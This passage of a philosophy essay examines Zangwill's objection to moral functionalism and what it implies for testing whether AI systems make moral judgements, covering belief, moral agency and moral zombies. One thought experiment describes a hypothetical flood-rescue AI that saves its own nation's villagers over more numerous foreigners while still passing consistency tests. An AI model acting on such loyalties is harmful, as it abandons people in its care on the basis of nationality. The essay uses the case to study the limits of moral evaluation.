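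Lange himself argues that partiality is legitimate when it gives meaning to a person's life, which requires that its object be worthy of special concern. Racist commitments fail this condition. Other philosophers may reject the condition, but they would hardly accuse Lange of misunderstanding the word "legitimate".

The argument does not depend on Göring's biography. If he was a cynic who cared only about power, a sincere believer in the same hierarchy would serve equally well as the example.

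Step 5 is less secure. One of Jackson and Pettit's examples is that inflicting suffering is bad, but someone who thinks murderers deserve to suffer could deny this without confusion, at least as a claim about all suffering. "Killing is typically wrong" is harder to reject, because "typically" allows many exceptions. Even someone with Göring's outlook might accept it. But the more exceptions a clause allows, the less we can learn from it about which acts are wrong, and Jackson and Pettit need the clauses to be informative enough to pick out a property.

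### Mature morality and hidden meanings

Jackson and Pettit can reply that their definition rests on mature folk morality, not on current beliefs. Göring's view would presumably not survive enough debate and reflection, so mature folk morality could include equal moral standing even though he denied it.

This reply implies that Göring is wrong, but it may also imply that he is confused, because if the mature clauses already determine what "right" means, people who reject them contradict the meanings of their own words. Hatzimoysis (2002), in *Analytical Descriptivism Revisited*, considers the claim that rightness is protecting your friends and harming your enemies. The claim seems meaningful even if it is false. But if it conflicts with a central part of mature folk morality, he argues, Jackson must say that anyone who makes it is misusing moral language. Jackson could accept this if he were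 proposing a better way to use moral words, but it is harder to accept in an account of what people already mean by them.

Jackson has an answer to the charge of misuse, which is that some conceptual truths are hard to see. He compares moral analysis to a long sum. Hatzimoysis gives this example:

145 = 9 + 38 + 11 + 35 + 1 + 12 + 8 + 6 + 3 + 5 + 17

Someone can understand every numeral in an equation and still doubt it, because they might have added wrongly. Similarly, someone might understand "right" but fail to work out what follows from the clauses that define it.

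The comparison was originally an answer to G. E. Moore's "open question argument". McPherson explains in *Semantic Challenges to Normative Realism* that Moore contrasted two questions. Anyone who understands "Is pleasure pleasant?" knows that the answer is yes. But someone can understand "Is pleasure good?" and still have doubts, so Moore concluded that "good" does not mean "pleasant". Zangwill's argument has a similar structure, but it involves a man who denies a claim rather than one who doubts it.

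McPherson notes that if moral words get their meanings from a whole network of connections, some conceptual truths may stay hidden even after long reflection. Doubt about an analysis would then be very modest evidence against it. More generally, if every correct analysis had to be obvious to anyone who understood the word, no analysis could be both correct and informative.

Whether this refutes step 2 depends on what "analytic" means. If denying an analytic truth always shows a failure to understand the words, step 2 is true by definition. Jackson needs a weaker sense, in which a claim is analytic if it follows from what the words mean, even if competent speakers can't see that it does. Step 2 is then false, because a competent speaker can work out the consequences wrongly.

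Hatzimoysis objects that the sum is a poor comparison. Both sides of the equation plainly refer to numbers, while philosophers dispute whether moral words refer to the same sort of property as descriptive words, or to anything at all. This difference is a good reason not to treat the comparison as evidence that moral properties are descriptive. But the sum still shows that people can understand a claim and wrongly reject something that follows from its meaning.

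A better objection is that Göring doesn't seem to have made that kind of mistake. If someone gets the sum wrong, we can take them through it two numbers at a time, and they will accept each step. To correct Göring in this way, we would have to prove equal moral standing from premises he already accepted. Some philosophers in the Kantian tradition have attempted such a proof, but no attempt has won general acceptance. Göring seems to have disagreed about one of the starting points.

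### Must every clause be analytic?

The most effective reply is to deny step 1. Jackson and Pettit define the moral words by the whole theory and allow a property to count as rightness if it fits the theory closely enough, so they don't need each clause to be analytic.

Suppose, to simplify, that mature folk morality has ten equally important clauses, and that a property counts as rightness if it makes at least eight of them true. Then it is analytic that if any act is right, at least eight clauses are true, but no particular clause is analytic. Göring could reject the clause on equal standing and one other without contradicting the meaning of any word.

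This reply deals with Göring as long as he accepted most of the other clauses. It also fits how we would respond to stranger views. If a man said that stepping on the cracks in the pavement was the only wrong act, and that murder, theft and cruelty were all fine, we might well doubt that he meant what we do by "wrong". If so, the input clauses together constrain the meaning of the word, even though people can reject any one of them.

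But some people could reject far more than Göring did without raising that doubt. A society of warriors might think that a man must kill anyone who insults him, that mercy is shameful, and that contact with foreigners is polluting. They may reject most of our ten clauses, but they teach their code to their children, feel guilty when they break it, and condemn those who ignore it. If a visitor tells them that it is wrong to kill a man over an insult, they seem to disagree with her rather than to be talking about something else.

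Jackson and Pettit could accommodate the warriors by requiring a looser fit, or by using only the clauses that all moral systems share. Hatzimoysis doubts that the shared clauses would be informative enough. They might include only trivial claims, such as that a virtuous person does the morally right thing, which don't help us identify which acts are right. Including substantive views about justice would exclude people who reject those views, but without them the definition may not pick out any property.

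Another option is to drop the input clauses and define moral concepts by what goes on inside the people who use them. Neil Sinclair defends a theory of this kind, in which the relevant roles are "narrow" and include links to motivational states such as desires. Göring and his critics could then share the concept of wrongness because it guides their reasoning and motives in the same way, even though they apply it to different acts. Zangwill's argument does not affect this form of functionalism. But Sinclair also argues that we cannot plausibly combine such a theory with the view that moral concepts refer to robust properties, and Jackson and Pettit want their definition to identify a moral property.

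Jackson and Pettit discuss a worry close to Zangwill's, that the meaning of a word like "impermissible" stays the same while we argue about which acts are impermissible. They reply that verdicts and meanings are less independent than that, since people can disagree about which substances are poisonous only if they agree on what it takes to be poisonous. They also ask what could fix the meanings of moral words if the clauses do not. Intending to mean what other people mean is not enough, because an intention can fail.

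Göring is a hard case for the comparison with poison. He and his critics disagreed about what it takes to have full moral standing, not just about who meets an agreed condition. They may have agreed on what follows from having it, such as that one may not kill such a person for convenience. That would be enough for them to be talking about the same thing, but it concerns the consequences of moral standing rather than the descriptive facts that confer it. It is fair to ask what else could fix the meanings of moral terms, but Zangwill can show that one theory of meaning is false without supplying another.

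### Three possible conclusions

Suppose that Zangwill is right about the input clauses. We could draw any of three conclusions, each stronger than the one before:

1. The link between moral words and their role in folk morality is not analytic.
2. Moral properties are not whatever properties fill that role.
3. No functional role, from folk morality or anywhere else, captures all there is to a moral property.

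The Göring example supports only conclusion 1. Before the discovery of hydrogen, a person could have insisted that water was an element without misunderstanding the word "water", even though water was H₂O. Likewise, rightness might be the property that fills the role in folk morality even if someone can deny this without confusion.

This would be a non-analytic moral functionalism, which treats the link between rightness and its role as a discovery. Its defender might argue that the best explanation of how people learn moral words, reason with them and act on them is that they are responding to the property that fills the role. Göring's mistake about moral standing would then be like the early chemist's mistake about water.

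Such a theory has to explain why "right" refers to that property, since the definition no longer does so. The best-known realist theory without analytic definitions is Richard Boyd's. As McPherson summarises it, a word refers to a natural kind if causal mechanisms tend over time to make people apply the word to roughly the members of that kind. "Good" refers to whatever natural property regulates our use of "good" in this way. Boyd's theory doesn't involve fitting the clauses, but a functionalist could adapt it by arguing that the property that regulates our use of "right" is also the one that best fits folk morality.

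Giving up the analytic link would still be a real loss for Jackson and Pettit. They use the definition to explain how we can know, without investigating the world, that two acts alike in every descriptive respect must be alike morally. If rightness were identical to a descriptive property but we had to discover this, the identity would explain why such acts can't differ morally, but not how we can know that just by thinking.

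Conclusion 2 requires a case in which rightness is not the property that fills the role. Göring is not such a case, because his views leave open which property fills the role and whether that property is rightness. Conclusion 3 is even harder to establish, because it requires ruling out every functional account, including those that don't mention folk morality. Zangwill believes that moral properties are distinct from natural ones, but he defends this non-naturalism separately, for example in *Brutalist non-naturalism and Hume's principle* (2018).

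### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons have an argument that would support conclusion 2. They first used it against Boyd and later against moral functionalism. It is based on Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a distant planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. A visitor from Earth says, "My glass is full of water." A Twin Earthling replies, "Your glass is not full of water." Putnam argued that "water" names H₂O in the visitor's language and XYZ in the Twin Earthling's, so both may be right, and they are not really disagreeing.

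People on Moral Twin Earth use the word "right" much as we do, to decide how to act, criticise one another and bring up their children. But the property that best fits their mature folk morality differs slightly from the one that best fits ours. Suppose ours is maximising happiness, while theirs is maximising happiness without ever breaking a promise.

Ann has promised to drive a colleague to the airport. On the day, she takes her nephews to the beach instead, and the colleague gets a taxi. The outing produces more happiness overall than the lift would have. An Earthling says, "What Ann did was right." A Twin Earthling says, "What Ann did was not right."

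If each speaker's word "right" gets its meaning from their own mature folk morality, both statements are true. The Earthling means that Ann maximised happiness, and the Twin Earthling means that she failed to meet a different condition, so they are talking past each other, like the two people with the glass of water. But that seems wrong. If Ann had asked them for advice, they would have told her to do opposite things, and neither would have been satisfied to learn that the other used "right" differently.

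Horgan and Timmons argue that if the inhabitants of the two planets really disagree, they must share a concept of rightness. That concept refers to the same property on both planets, unless its reference depends on who is speaking and when, as with "now" or "fashionable". But a different property fills the role on each planet, so on at least one planet "right" does not name the property that fills the role.

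*Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* lists several other theories that the thought experiment causes trouble for, including dispositional theories of value. Horgan and Timmons think it undercuts almost every form of moral realism that takes moral properties to be natural. A non-analytic functionalist is therefore no safer from it than Jackson and Pettit if she also thinks that "right" always names the property that fills the local role.

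Jackson could reply that the two peoples would eventually converge on the same mature morality, but the argument requires only that they *could* fail to. His hope that human beings will converge does not rule that out. He would have to show that any two communities that reflected well would converge. Jackson and Pettit could instead accept that the dispute about Ann is merely verbal, since they already admit that some apparent moral disagreements may be. This is harder to accept here, however, because the dispute looks like an ordinary moral disagreement.

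A more promising reply is that people can disagree without sharing a concept. Suppose one doctor calls a patient "fit to fly" because he will survive the journey, while another calls him "not fit to fly" because he will be in pain. Both statements are true, because the doctors mean different things by "fit to fly". But the doctors still disagree about whether the patient should board the plane. David Copp and David Merli suggest that the Earthling and the Twin Earthling might similarly disagree about what Ann should *do*, even if "right" means something different to each.

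This explains the apparent disagreement without assuming a shared meaning. But McPherson asks what it is to disagree about what to do. If it is to have conflicting beliefs about what Ann should do, we need an account of what "should" means, and we can run the thought experiment again on that word. If it is to have clashing plans or attitudes, accepting the reply may mean accepting non-cognitivism about an important part of moral thought. Non-cognitivism is the view that moral judgements express such attitudes rather than beliefs, and Horgan and Timmons use the thought experiment to support it.

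Merli also questions whether we would still see a real disagreement if we had the full story. Suppose each side has finished its moral enquiry and thinks it has decisive answers to everything the other says, and neither can persuade the other. We might then begin to doubt that they are discussing the same thing.

But a community's enquiry might end because of effective propaganda, and the community could still be talking about the same subject as everyone else, just as the Soviet followers of Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, were still talking about heredity. If we instead require the enquiry to have gone *well*, the two planets may also disagree about what counts as going well.

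Some philosophers try to show that both planets' words refer to the same property. Van Roojen suggests that certain properties are "reference magnets". These properties mark real divisions in the world, and words tend to refer to them even when people's use of the words fits them imperfectly. If only one such property roughly fits both planets' use of "right", both words refer to it. McPherson objects by supposing that the Twin Earthlings also have a second word, which applies to exactly the acts that we call right but which they never use to guide or criticise anyone. Their original word still seems the better translation of ours because it has the same practical role, even though they apply it to different acts.

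Sayre-McCord (1997), in *Good on Twin Earth*, thinks the argument seriously challenges his own realism, which avoids analytic definitions, but ultimately fails. On his view, as McPherson reports it, a moral kind regulates our use of "good", and we identify that kind by substantive moral enquiry rather than by the methods of natural science. This fits Zangwill's claim that questions of moral relevance are substantive. But if this enquiry is whatever moral philosophers actually do, different properties might guide it on different planets. If it is enquiry done properly, a naturalist also has to explain what "properly" refers to.

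Ralph Wedgwood gives the practical role of "ought" a larger part in fixing its meaning. He compares "ought" with "and". Someone grasps "and" if they infer "A and B" from A together with B, and infer each of A and B from "A and B". These rules are enough to fix what the word contributes to the truth of a sentence. Wedgwood argues that the concept of "ought" has a comparable rule, by which someone who believes that she ought to do something is committed to intending to do it. If the Twin Earthlings' word follows this rule, it means the same as ours, whatever acts they apply it to. Otherwise they have a very different concept, and it is no surprise that the two sides talk past each other.

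Unlike the rules for "and", Wedgwood's rule doesn't obviously settle which acts we ought to do. To settle this, he adds that intention by its nature aims at action worth choosing, which McPherson notes is open to doubt. If Wedgwood is right, conclusion 3 faces a serious obstacle, because a role would fix the reference of "ought" without any input clauses, though it would be a role in practical reasoning rather than a place in folk morality.

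McPherson uses a dilemma to connect Moral Twin Earth with Zangwill's argument. If a realist builds too much moral content into the meaning of a moral word, people can reject that content without confusion, as Göring did. If she builds in too little and relies on causes to fix the reference, the word may refer to different things in communities that seem to share it. A theory that combines some content with some causal regulation may be too weak to pick out any one property.

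The dilemma is a strong objection to existing forms of moral functionalism, but it does not yet refute them. McPherson points out that philosophers have raised similar arguments against non-cognitivists, and that every informative theory of reference has serious difficulties. The problem raised by Moral Twin Earth may therefore be a general difficulty in explaining reference, rather than a special one for theories that identify rightness with a natural property.

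### Must natural properties fill the roles?

Van Roojen raises a different doubt about Jackson and Pettit's theory. Even if their definition of "right" is correct, it may not follow that rightness is a natural property.

Their Ramsey sentence contains no moral words, but a variable such as x₁ can stand for any kind of property. Moore could say that x₁ is a simple, non-natural property that certain acts have, that people can recognise, and that moves them to act. If this non-natural property fits the clauses, it makes the Ramsey sentence true. Similarly, "the person who wrote this letter" contains no supernatural words, but it refers to a ghost if a ghost wrote the letter.

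Similarly, functionalism about mental states does not by itself imply that the mind is physical, because something immaterial might play the role of pain. Jackson and Pettit accept this, but they deny that a follower of Moore can argue in the same way that something non-natural might play the role of rightness. They understand a non-natural property as one that we can pick out *only* with moral words. Their definition picks out rightness without any, so on this understanding rightness cannot be non-natural.

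This answer is too easy. Describing a property as the one that fills a certain role doesn't tell us what the property is like, just as describing the ghost as the writer of the letter doesn't make it physical. A follower of Moore can say that only moral words express the nature of rightness, while admitting that other words can refer to it. Van Roojen also asks Jackson and Pettit to clarify in what sense the properties are natural. Being describable in non-moral words seems too weak if a phrase like "whatever fills this role" is enough.

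They must therefore rely on their argument from supervenience to show that moral properties are descriptive. Majors (2005), in *Moral Discourse and Descriptive Properties*, notes that Allan Gibbard has since made a similar argument. To apply the argument to properties, Jackson needs the principle that two predicates name the same property if they apply to the same things in every possible world.

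*Information and Necessarily Coextensive Properties* (2012), a blog post, questions this principle. Given a complete list of the features that make acts right, an act is right if and only if it has at least one of them, in every possible world. But it does not obviously follow that being right *is* having one of those features. If Ann had driven her colleague to the airport, keeping her promise might have made her act right, but we can distinguish what makes an act right from its being right.

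If moral and natural properties are distinct, one might ask why they always go together. Zangwill agrees that they must, since he holds in *Moral Dependence and Natural Properties* that a bad act always has some non-moral property that makes it bad. He denies that such a connection between distinct properties is mysterious. But Jackson and Pettit also ask how anyone could know which acts have a non-natural property, and how different speakers could refer to the same one. A philosopher who accepts their definition but thinks a non-natural property fills the role still has to answer both questions.

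## Whether the objection carries over to AI systems

Zangwill's objection to moral functionalism is about what rightness is and what "right" means, whereas people use passed tests to draw conclusions about what an AI system can do or what it is. Someone could accept everything Zangwill says about rightness and still think that a language model is an excellent moral judge, or even a moral agent.

Even if rightness is not a functional property, a system with a suitable functional organisation might still recognise right acts, because a judge of rightness doesn't have to share the nature of rightness. Similarly, some jewellers test a ring for gold with a handheld instrument that fires X-rays at it and measures the energies of the X-rays that come back, which differ between elements. The instrument doesn't need to contain gold, and it works whichever theory of the word "gold" is correct.

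The instrument works because gold atoms reliably affect X-rays in a certain way. A moral detector would also need something to respond to, and on Zangwill's own view it would have this, because some natural fact always makes a bad act bad. In his example, an act by the Roman emperor Caligula is bad, perhaps because Caligula takes pleasure in causing pain for its own sake. A system that could tell when someone was enjoying another person's pain could pick out many bad acts, even if it had no other access to badness. Humans, too, may have access to badness only through natural facts like this one.

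A fact that makes one act bad does not guarantee that similar acts are bad, because other facts can defeat it. Smashing a stranger's window is normally wrong because it damages his property, but not if it is the only way to get his child out of a fire. Zangwill thinks there are indefinitely many possible defeaters, so no finite checklist could detect wrongness perfectly. This makes moral judgement hard for both machines and people, whether or not rightness is a functional property.

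The opposite inference fails too. Suppose that moral functionalism is true and that maximising happiness fills the role of rightness. A spreadsheet that added up the expected happiness from each option could then identify the right one, but nobody would call it a moral agent.

### Microscopes and weather models

A theory of moral properties can still affect what we should want a moral machine to do. *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems* (Frank and Klincewicz, 2016) contrasts what moral realists and antirealists can hope for from such a machine. Realists think that moral facts don't depend on our opinions, so they can hope for a machine that works like a microscope and reveals moral facts that people miss. Antirealists think there are no such facts, so they can expect a machine only to simulate how people form moral judgements, flaws included, much as a computer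 model simulates the weather.

The same answer could be a success for one kind of machine and a failure for the other. Frank and Klincewicz mention that people's willingness to help each victim tends to fall as the number of victims rises. Suppose that a model advising a charity gives the same weight to each victim of a large famine as to each victim of a small one. It may have corrected a human bias if it is supposed to be a microscope, but it has made an error if it is supposed to simulate human judgement. Agreement with typical human verdicts is therefore a sensible standard for a simulation but a poor one for a microscope.

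The contrast is too simple for some antirealists, who also distinguish better moral attitudes from worse ones, and Frank and Klincewicz acknowledge that they are simplifying. Frank and Klincewicz also identify a problem for the realist. To check the microscope, we would have to compare its answers with our own principles and our judgements about other cases. If it disagreed with our most careful conclusions, it would be unclear whether to trust it or ourselves.

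A manufacturer can check a gold detector against samples that chemists have analysed by another method, but nobody has examples of right action that all sides accept. The comparison with gold therefore shows that a moral detector is possible, but it doesn't show that we could recognise one.

So we can't infer the limits of AI directly from the nature of rightness. But three of Zangwill's ideas still bear on moral tests. He developed them to explain human thought, so applying them to machines is a reconstruction rather than his own claim.

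### A fluent system with Göring's loyalties

Zangwill uses the example of Göring to argue that questions about what matters morally are substantive. If so, a system could use moral words correctly and still be badly wrong about morality.

Suppose a system that sends out rescue boats during floods cares only about members of one nation. It has one boat and must choose between a village with 100 of them and one with 400 foreigners. It sends the boat to the 100 and explains that abandoning one's own people is a betrayal. When both villages belong to the favoured nation, it chooses the larger one, unless it learns that the larger village is safe on high ground. It also condemns officials who sell places on the boat.

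This system would pass a test of moral vocabulary. It could also do very well on tests of coherence: its verdicts might not change when the tester rewords the question, and its ranking of wrongs might be transitive. It could even pass a test that requires it to choose any permitted option that everyone affected prefers, because the people it favours would also prefer that option and the system would choose it for their sake.

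Moral knowledge requires at least that one's moral beliefs are true, so fluent and consistent moral talk can't by itself show that a system has it. This conclusion doesn't depend on all of Zangwill's argument. Jackson and Pettit could also say that Göring understood moral words fairly well but was badly wrong about how to apply them.

A tester can reveal the rescue system's preference for one nation by swapping only the inhabitants of the two villages. The system will then send the boat to the other village. Most people would call this preference a mistake, but many would also accept that an embassy evacuating a war zone may give priority to its own citizens. A tester who fails the rescue system and passes the embassy is judging which loyalties are legitimate.

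This is the answer-key problem again, and Zangwill's view helps to explain why a better-designed test could not avoid it. If the meaning of "wrong" doesn't determine which loyalties are acceptable, testers can't use it to decide which ones to count as acceptable.

A system might also reject Göring's outlook only because its developers trained it on texts that reject it. With different texts, the same method might have produced the rescue system. But a child who grew up among Göring's admirers might have shared his views too, and we don't conclude that people with better upbringings lack moral knowledge. It would be more worrying if a system treated foreigners fairly only when they belonged to groups mentioned in its training. Testers could check for this by inventing a nationality and seeing whether the system treats its members fairly.

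None of this shows whether such a system is a moral agent. The Nuremberg tribunal held Göring responsible for his crimes, which would have made no sense if his views had disqualified him from moral agency. A system that shared his views might be a very bad moral agent or not an agent at all, and we could not tell which by testing its opinions. Göring's example is therefore more useful for assessing claims about moral competence than about moral agency.

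### Whether a test can reveal moral beliefs

The rescue system says that loyalty is a duty. Whether it believes this depends partly on what makes a state a belief.

Elizabeth Anscombe compared a man's shopping list with the notes of a detective who follows him round the shops. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the notes. Later philosophers used the story to explain how beliefs and desires differ in "direction of fit". A belief, like the detective's notes, is supposed to fit the world, while a desire, like the shopping list, is something the world is supposed to fit.

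Michael Smith interpreted this as a difference in functional role. Roughly, a person's belief that the road is dry tends to disappear when the road looks wet to them. A desire for the road to be dry tends to persist in that case and dispose the person to make it dry. If this is right, testers could look for beliefs in an AI system by giving it new information and seeing which of its states disappear.

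Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reply that beliefs and desires don't always behave like this. An experienced driver who sees an apparent puddle on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. A fair-weather fan may lose her desire for a team to win as soon as she sees it losing. Smith could say that a perception makes someone give up a belief only when they take the perception to be accurate, but taking it to be accurate is a belief, so the explanation of belief would be circular.

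Zangwill argued instead, in "Direction of Fit and Normative Functionalism" (1998), that belief and desire differ in what they make rational and what makes them rational. As Sobel and Copp report it, a state is a belief that *p* only if a perceptual experience that *p* would make it rational, and a desire that *p* only if it would, by itself, make it rational to intend to bring *p* about. This account distinguishes mental states by norms instead of by causes and effects, so it is not functionalism in the usual sense, despite the paper's title.

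Sobel and Copp think that Zangwill faces the same difficulty as Smith, since he also has to describe a perceptual experience that bears on beliefs without already being a belief. But Zangwill has a better reply. In *Normativity and the Metaphysics of Mind* (2009), he says that other considerations can outweigh these norms. If you seem to see a dagger, you have some reason to believe there is one, even if you know you are hallucinating. Similarly, the driver might have an outweighed reason to believe that the road is wet without tending to believe it at all.

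The account fits moral beliefs less well. We can see a man leave his neighbours to drown, but it is not obvious what perceptual experience would make it rational to believe that loyalty is a duty. At least, the account needs more detail about beliefs that we reach by reasoning.

For AI, the most important part of Zangwill's view is that a person can be subject to a norm without having any tendency to obey it. Burglars have a duty not to steal, and people with inconsistent beliefs ought to revise them even if they never will. So an AI system could have moral beliefs and still give erratic answers on a test.

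The rescue system could also give all the right answers without having beliefs. A person who insists that a freezing room is warm as she watches her breath freeze is irrational, but a thermostat that reads 20 degrees in the same room is only broken. Suppose the system's answer on Monday is that foreigners' lives count for nothing, and its answer on Tuesday is that all lives count equally. These answers are inconsistent, but so are two contradictory entries in an encyclopaedia, and nobody calls the encyclopaedia irrational. To call the system irrational, we must already think it has beliefs, and the transcript looks the same whether or not it does.

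On Zangwill's account, the dispositions that a test reveals can't settle whether a system has moral beliefs, though they might still be evidence. In 1998 he held that to have a belief is to be subject to certain norms. He later held instead that a belief has a nature of its own, which explains why the believer is subject to those norms. He leaves open whether physical states can realise this nature. If a brain can realise it, a computer might too, and behaviour could be evidence of a machine's beliefs as it is of other people's.

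He doesn't say what this nature consists in, which is a problem for testers. The best clue is his emphasis on first-person reasoning. When people reason this way, they notice what they believe or want, conclude that they therefore ought to believe or intend something else, and try to do so. A language model can write sentences that describe this process, but it may only be imitating its training data, which is full of such sentences.

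Other philosophers reject the account altogether. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, denies that beliefs have distinctive norms. On his view, we sometimes ought to adopt a belief, but only because of something more general, such as moral or personal value. If he is right, being subject to special norms can't be what makes a state a belief, so the account gives no reason to doubt that tests can reveal beliefs.

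Philosophers also disagree about whether a moral judgement has to come with some motivation. Those who say it does are called motivational internalists, and Frank and Klincewicz explain that many of them conclude that psychopaths who talk about right and wrong aren't really making moral judgements. They would have to say the same of an AI system that had no motivation to act on its verdicts. Externalists say that someone can make a moral judgement without being motivated to act on it.

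Frank and Klincewicz point out that externalism would make an engineer's job easier, although this is no reason to think it true. Zangwill is an externalist, and argues against internalism in "The indifference argument" (2008, listed on PhilPeople's *Nick Zangwill* page). So although he rejects moral functionalism, he doesn't oppose machine moral judgement on every point. On his view, the rescue system could judge that leaving people to drown is wrong without being moved to save anyone, if it was capable of judgement at all.

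### Asking what makes an act bad

Zangwill's account of how moral facts depend on natural ones leads to a more practical test. What he calls the Because Constraint has two parts:

- If something has a moral property M, it has some natural property N such that it is M because it is N.
- If people judge that something has M, they should think that it has some natural property N such that it is M because it is N.

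Someone making a moral judgment needs to have a basis for it in mind, but doesn't need a moral theory. They might think that cutting up one person to save five is wrong because of what the act involves, without knowing whether the deeper explanation is Kantian, religious or something else.

Only some facts can make an act right or wrong. The fact that 2 + 2 = 4, for example, can't be what makes killing for fun wrong. Zangwill thinks that the facts that make something good or bad always include someone's mental states. He says this holds even for an undetected virus, which may seem to be a counterexample, because the virus is bad at least partly for making people's mental lives unhappier or shorter.

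To turn the constraint into a test, suppose that the manager of a care home reads a resident's private letters aloud at dinner and the other residents laugh. The tester proceeds in four steps:

1. Ask the system whether the act was bad and, if so, what made it bad. "It was unethical" is not enough. Zangwill allows one moral fact to depend on another, but the explanation must eventually reach a natural fact, such as "It humiliated her."
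2. Remove that fact. In a new version, the resident has poor eyesight, asked the manager to read out her funny letters, and enjoys the laughter. If the system still says that the act was bad because it humiliated her, its verdict did not depend on the reason it gave.
3. Put the same fact in another case. A football coach humiliates a player by reading his love letters to the team. The system should condemn this too, or identify a relevant difference.
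4. If the system identifies a difference, see whether it treats that difference the same way elsewhere.

The last step is necessary because of defeaters. A barrister who reads a defendant's letters aloud in court may humiliate him just as badly, but the jury may need to hear them. A system can approve of the barrister's conduct without contradicting itself. But it should give similar weight to the need for evidence in other trials, and it would fail if it invented a new excuse for every case.

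This resembles the test in which testers vary the details of Sam's lie to his wife, but the testers don't need to decide in advance which details are relevant. The system names the relevant feature, and the testers check whether its verdicts follow that feature. The test therefore needs less of a moral standard, but it also shows less. Passing is evidence that a system's verdicts depend on the reasons it gives, but not that those reasons are good. The rescue system, for example, could pass by naming nationality, changing its verdict whenever the nationality changed, and following the same rule in the next flood.

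Zangwill also distinguishes what makes an act bad from a person's evidence that it is bad. If a trusted friend tells you that the manager behaved badly, your evidence is what your friend said, but the humiliation is what made the behaviour bad. Language models learn about morality largely from what people have written, but relying on testimony does not by itself violate the Because Constraint. Testers should therefore ask a model what makes the act bad rather than how it knows that the act is bad.

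Zangwill regards the constraint as a norm that applies to everyone who makes moral judgements, and people can break norms, so a single lapse by an AI system would show little. Regular failure would be a good reason to doubt that the system's verdicts were moral judgements. Conforming to the constraint is also not unique to moral thought, since a football referee should be able to say what made a player offside.

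### The functionalist reply

Many philosophers of machine ethics would say that we can identify a moral agent without settling whether it has genuine beliefs. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, calls their position "machine ethics functionalism", the view that moral agency requires only that a system perform certain functions.

Gudmunsen's example is Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, who talks and acts much like the human crew. Machine ethics functionalists regard him as a moral agent because of how he functions. Their opponents, the "standardists", also require genuine beliefs and intentions, and often consciousness.

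The machine ethics functionalist John Danaher defends ethical behaviourism. He accepts that inner mental states may ultimately be what matters, but thinks behaviour is sufficient evidence of them. Mark Coeckelbergh suggests we can remain agnostic about what goes on inside a machine and consider how it appears to us. On either view, we could learn most of what we need to know from a sufficiently broad behavioural test.

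Gudmunsen thinks such agnosticism is risky. If having beliefs differs from merely behaving in ways that we can usefully describe as belief, then responding to moral reasons plausibly requires having beliefs. Scientists might discover that only brains can have beliefs, and philosophers who had stayed out of the dispute would then find it hard to defend their view that Data is a moral agent.

Gudmunsen therefore recommends combining functionalism about moral agency with functionalism about mental states, as Christian List and Thomas Powers do. On this view, the rescue system believes that a village is under water if it has an internal state that carries this information and guides where it sends the boat. Kendy Hess argues similarly that companies have beliefs, because they gather information and act on it.

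This gives machine ethics functionalists a good reason to want functionalism about mental states to be true, but only a weak reason to believe it. Gudmunsen admits that guarding against a future discovery may not be a very appealing justification. Zangwill would also object that internal causes and effects leave out the norms that come with beliefs. Some other theories hold that the content of a mental state depends on evolutionary history, which would probably mean that existing AI systems have no beliefs. But the functionalist view has one clear advantage over Zangwill's, because researchers can use it to decide what to look for inside a system.

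Even Gudmunsen doesn't think that responding to moral reasons is enough for moral agency. A moral agent must also be autonomous, and Gudmunsen argues that traditional artificial systems can't be both autonomous and responsive to moral reasons. A machine that depends on its designers' moral views defers to them, so it isn't responsible for its verdicts. The comparison with groups is limited in a similar way, because a trade union can respond to moral reasons through its members, and a machine has no members. A functionalist could therefore accept a system's excellent test results, agree that it has beliefs, and still deny that it is a moral agent.

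What a passed test loses thus depends on which functionalism we reject:

| View | What it claims | What follows for a passed test if we deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism about mental states | A state is a belief, desire or pain because of its functional role. | The right dispositions are not enough to give a system moral beliefs, although they may still be evidence of them. |
| Moral functionalism | Moral words get their meanings from their role in folk morality and name the properties that fill that role. | Nothing follows about whether the system is competent or an agent. If the reason for denying it is that moral relevance is substantive, testers must also judge whether the system cares about the right things. |
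| Functionalism about moral agency | The right functional organisation is enough to make something a moral agent. | Even conclusive evidence of the right organisation would leave it open whether the system is a moral agent. It could still be morally competent. |

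## Consciousness and understanding as conditions of moral agency

Opponents of functionalism about moral agency disagree about what a system with the right functional organisation might still lack. The main candidates are feelings, an understanding of what moral words mean, a life of one's own, and the ability to act for moral reasons.

### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, takes the zombies of the philosophy of mind, which behave as people do but have no experiences, and applies the idea to ethics. A moral zombie might give to charity, betray a friend and apologise, all without feeling generosity, malice or remorse. Véliz grants that we can imagine such a creature but denies that it would be a moral agent. She thinks algorithms are a partial version of it, because they make some of the decisions that people make, such as whom to hire, and feel nothing. We can set out her argument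 in five steps:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, such as the fact that an act would hurt someone.
2. To act for that reason, one must understand what it is to be hurt, and care about it.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can understand this or care about it.
4. Moral zombies and algorithms feel neither.
5. So neither moral zombies nor algorithms are moral agents.

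Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps aside. Véliz doubts that the zombie has responded to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. She accepts that experience of other kinds of pain can be enough, as when a man sympathises with a woman in labour. Her account of caring follows David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some passion. She says that a system that feels nothing could have a "value" only as an item on a list, perhaps with a numerical weight.

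In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) rejects both parts of step 3. On understanding, she points out that we can think about pain from the outside, as we do when someone else is in pain. A person who has never lost anyone can have the concept of grief, and a person who has never had to flee a country can see why it matters morally that someone is a refugee.

These examples are weaker than they look because everyone in them has felt something, and Véliz already allows that people can extrapolate from one kind of suffering to another. Semler also cites the philosopher Lidal Dror, who argues that what matters is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, rather than exactly what the hurt feels like. But a being that had never felt anything would lack more than the exact feeling. It might know that pain makes people cry out, lose sleep and pay for treatment without knowing what they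 are trying to escape.

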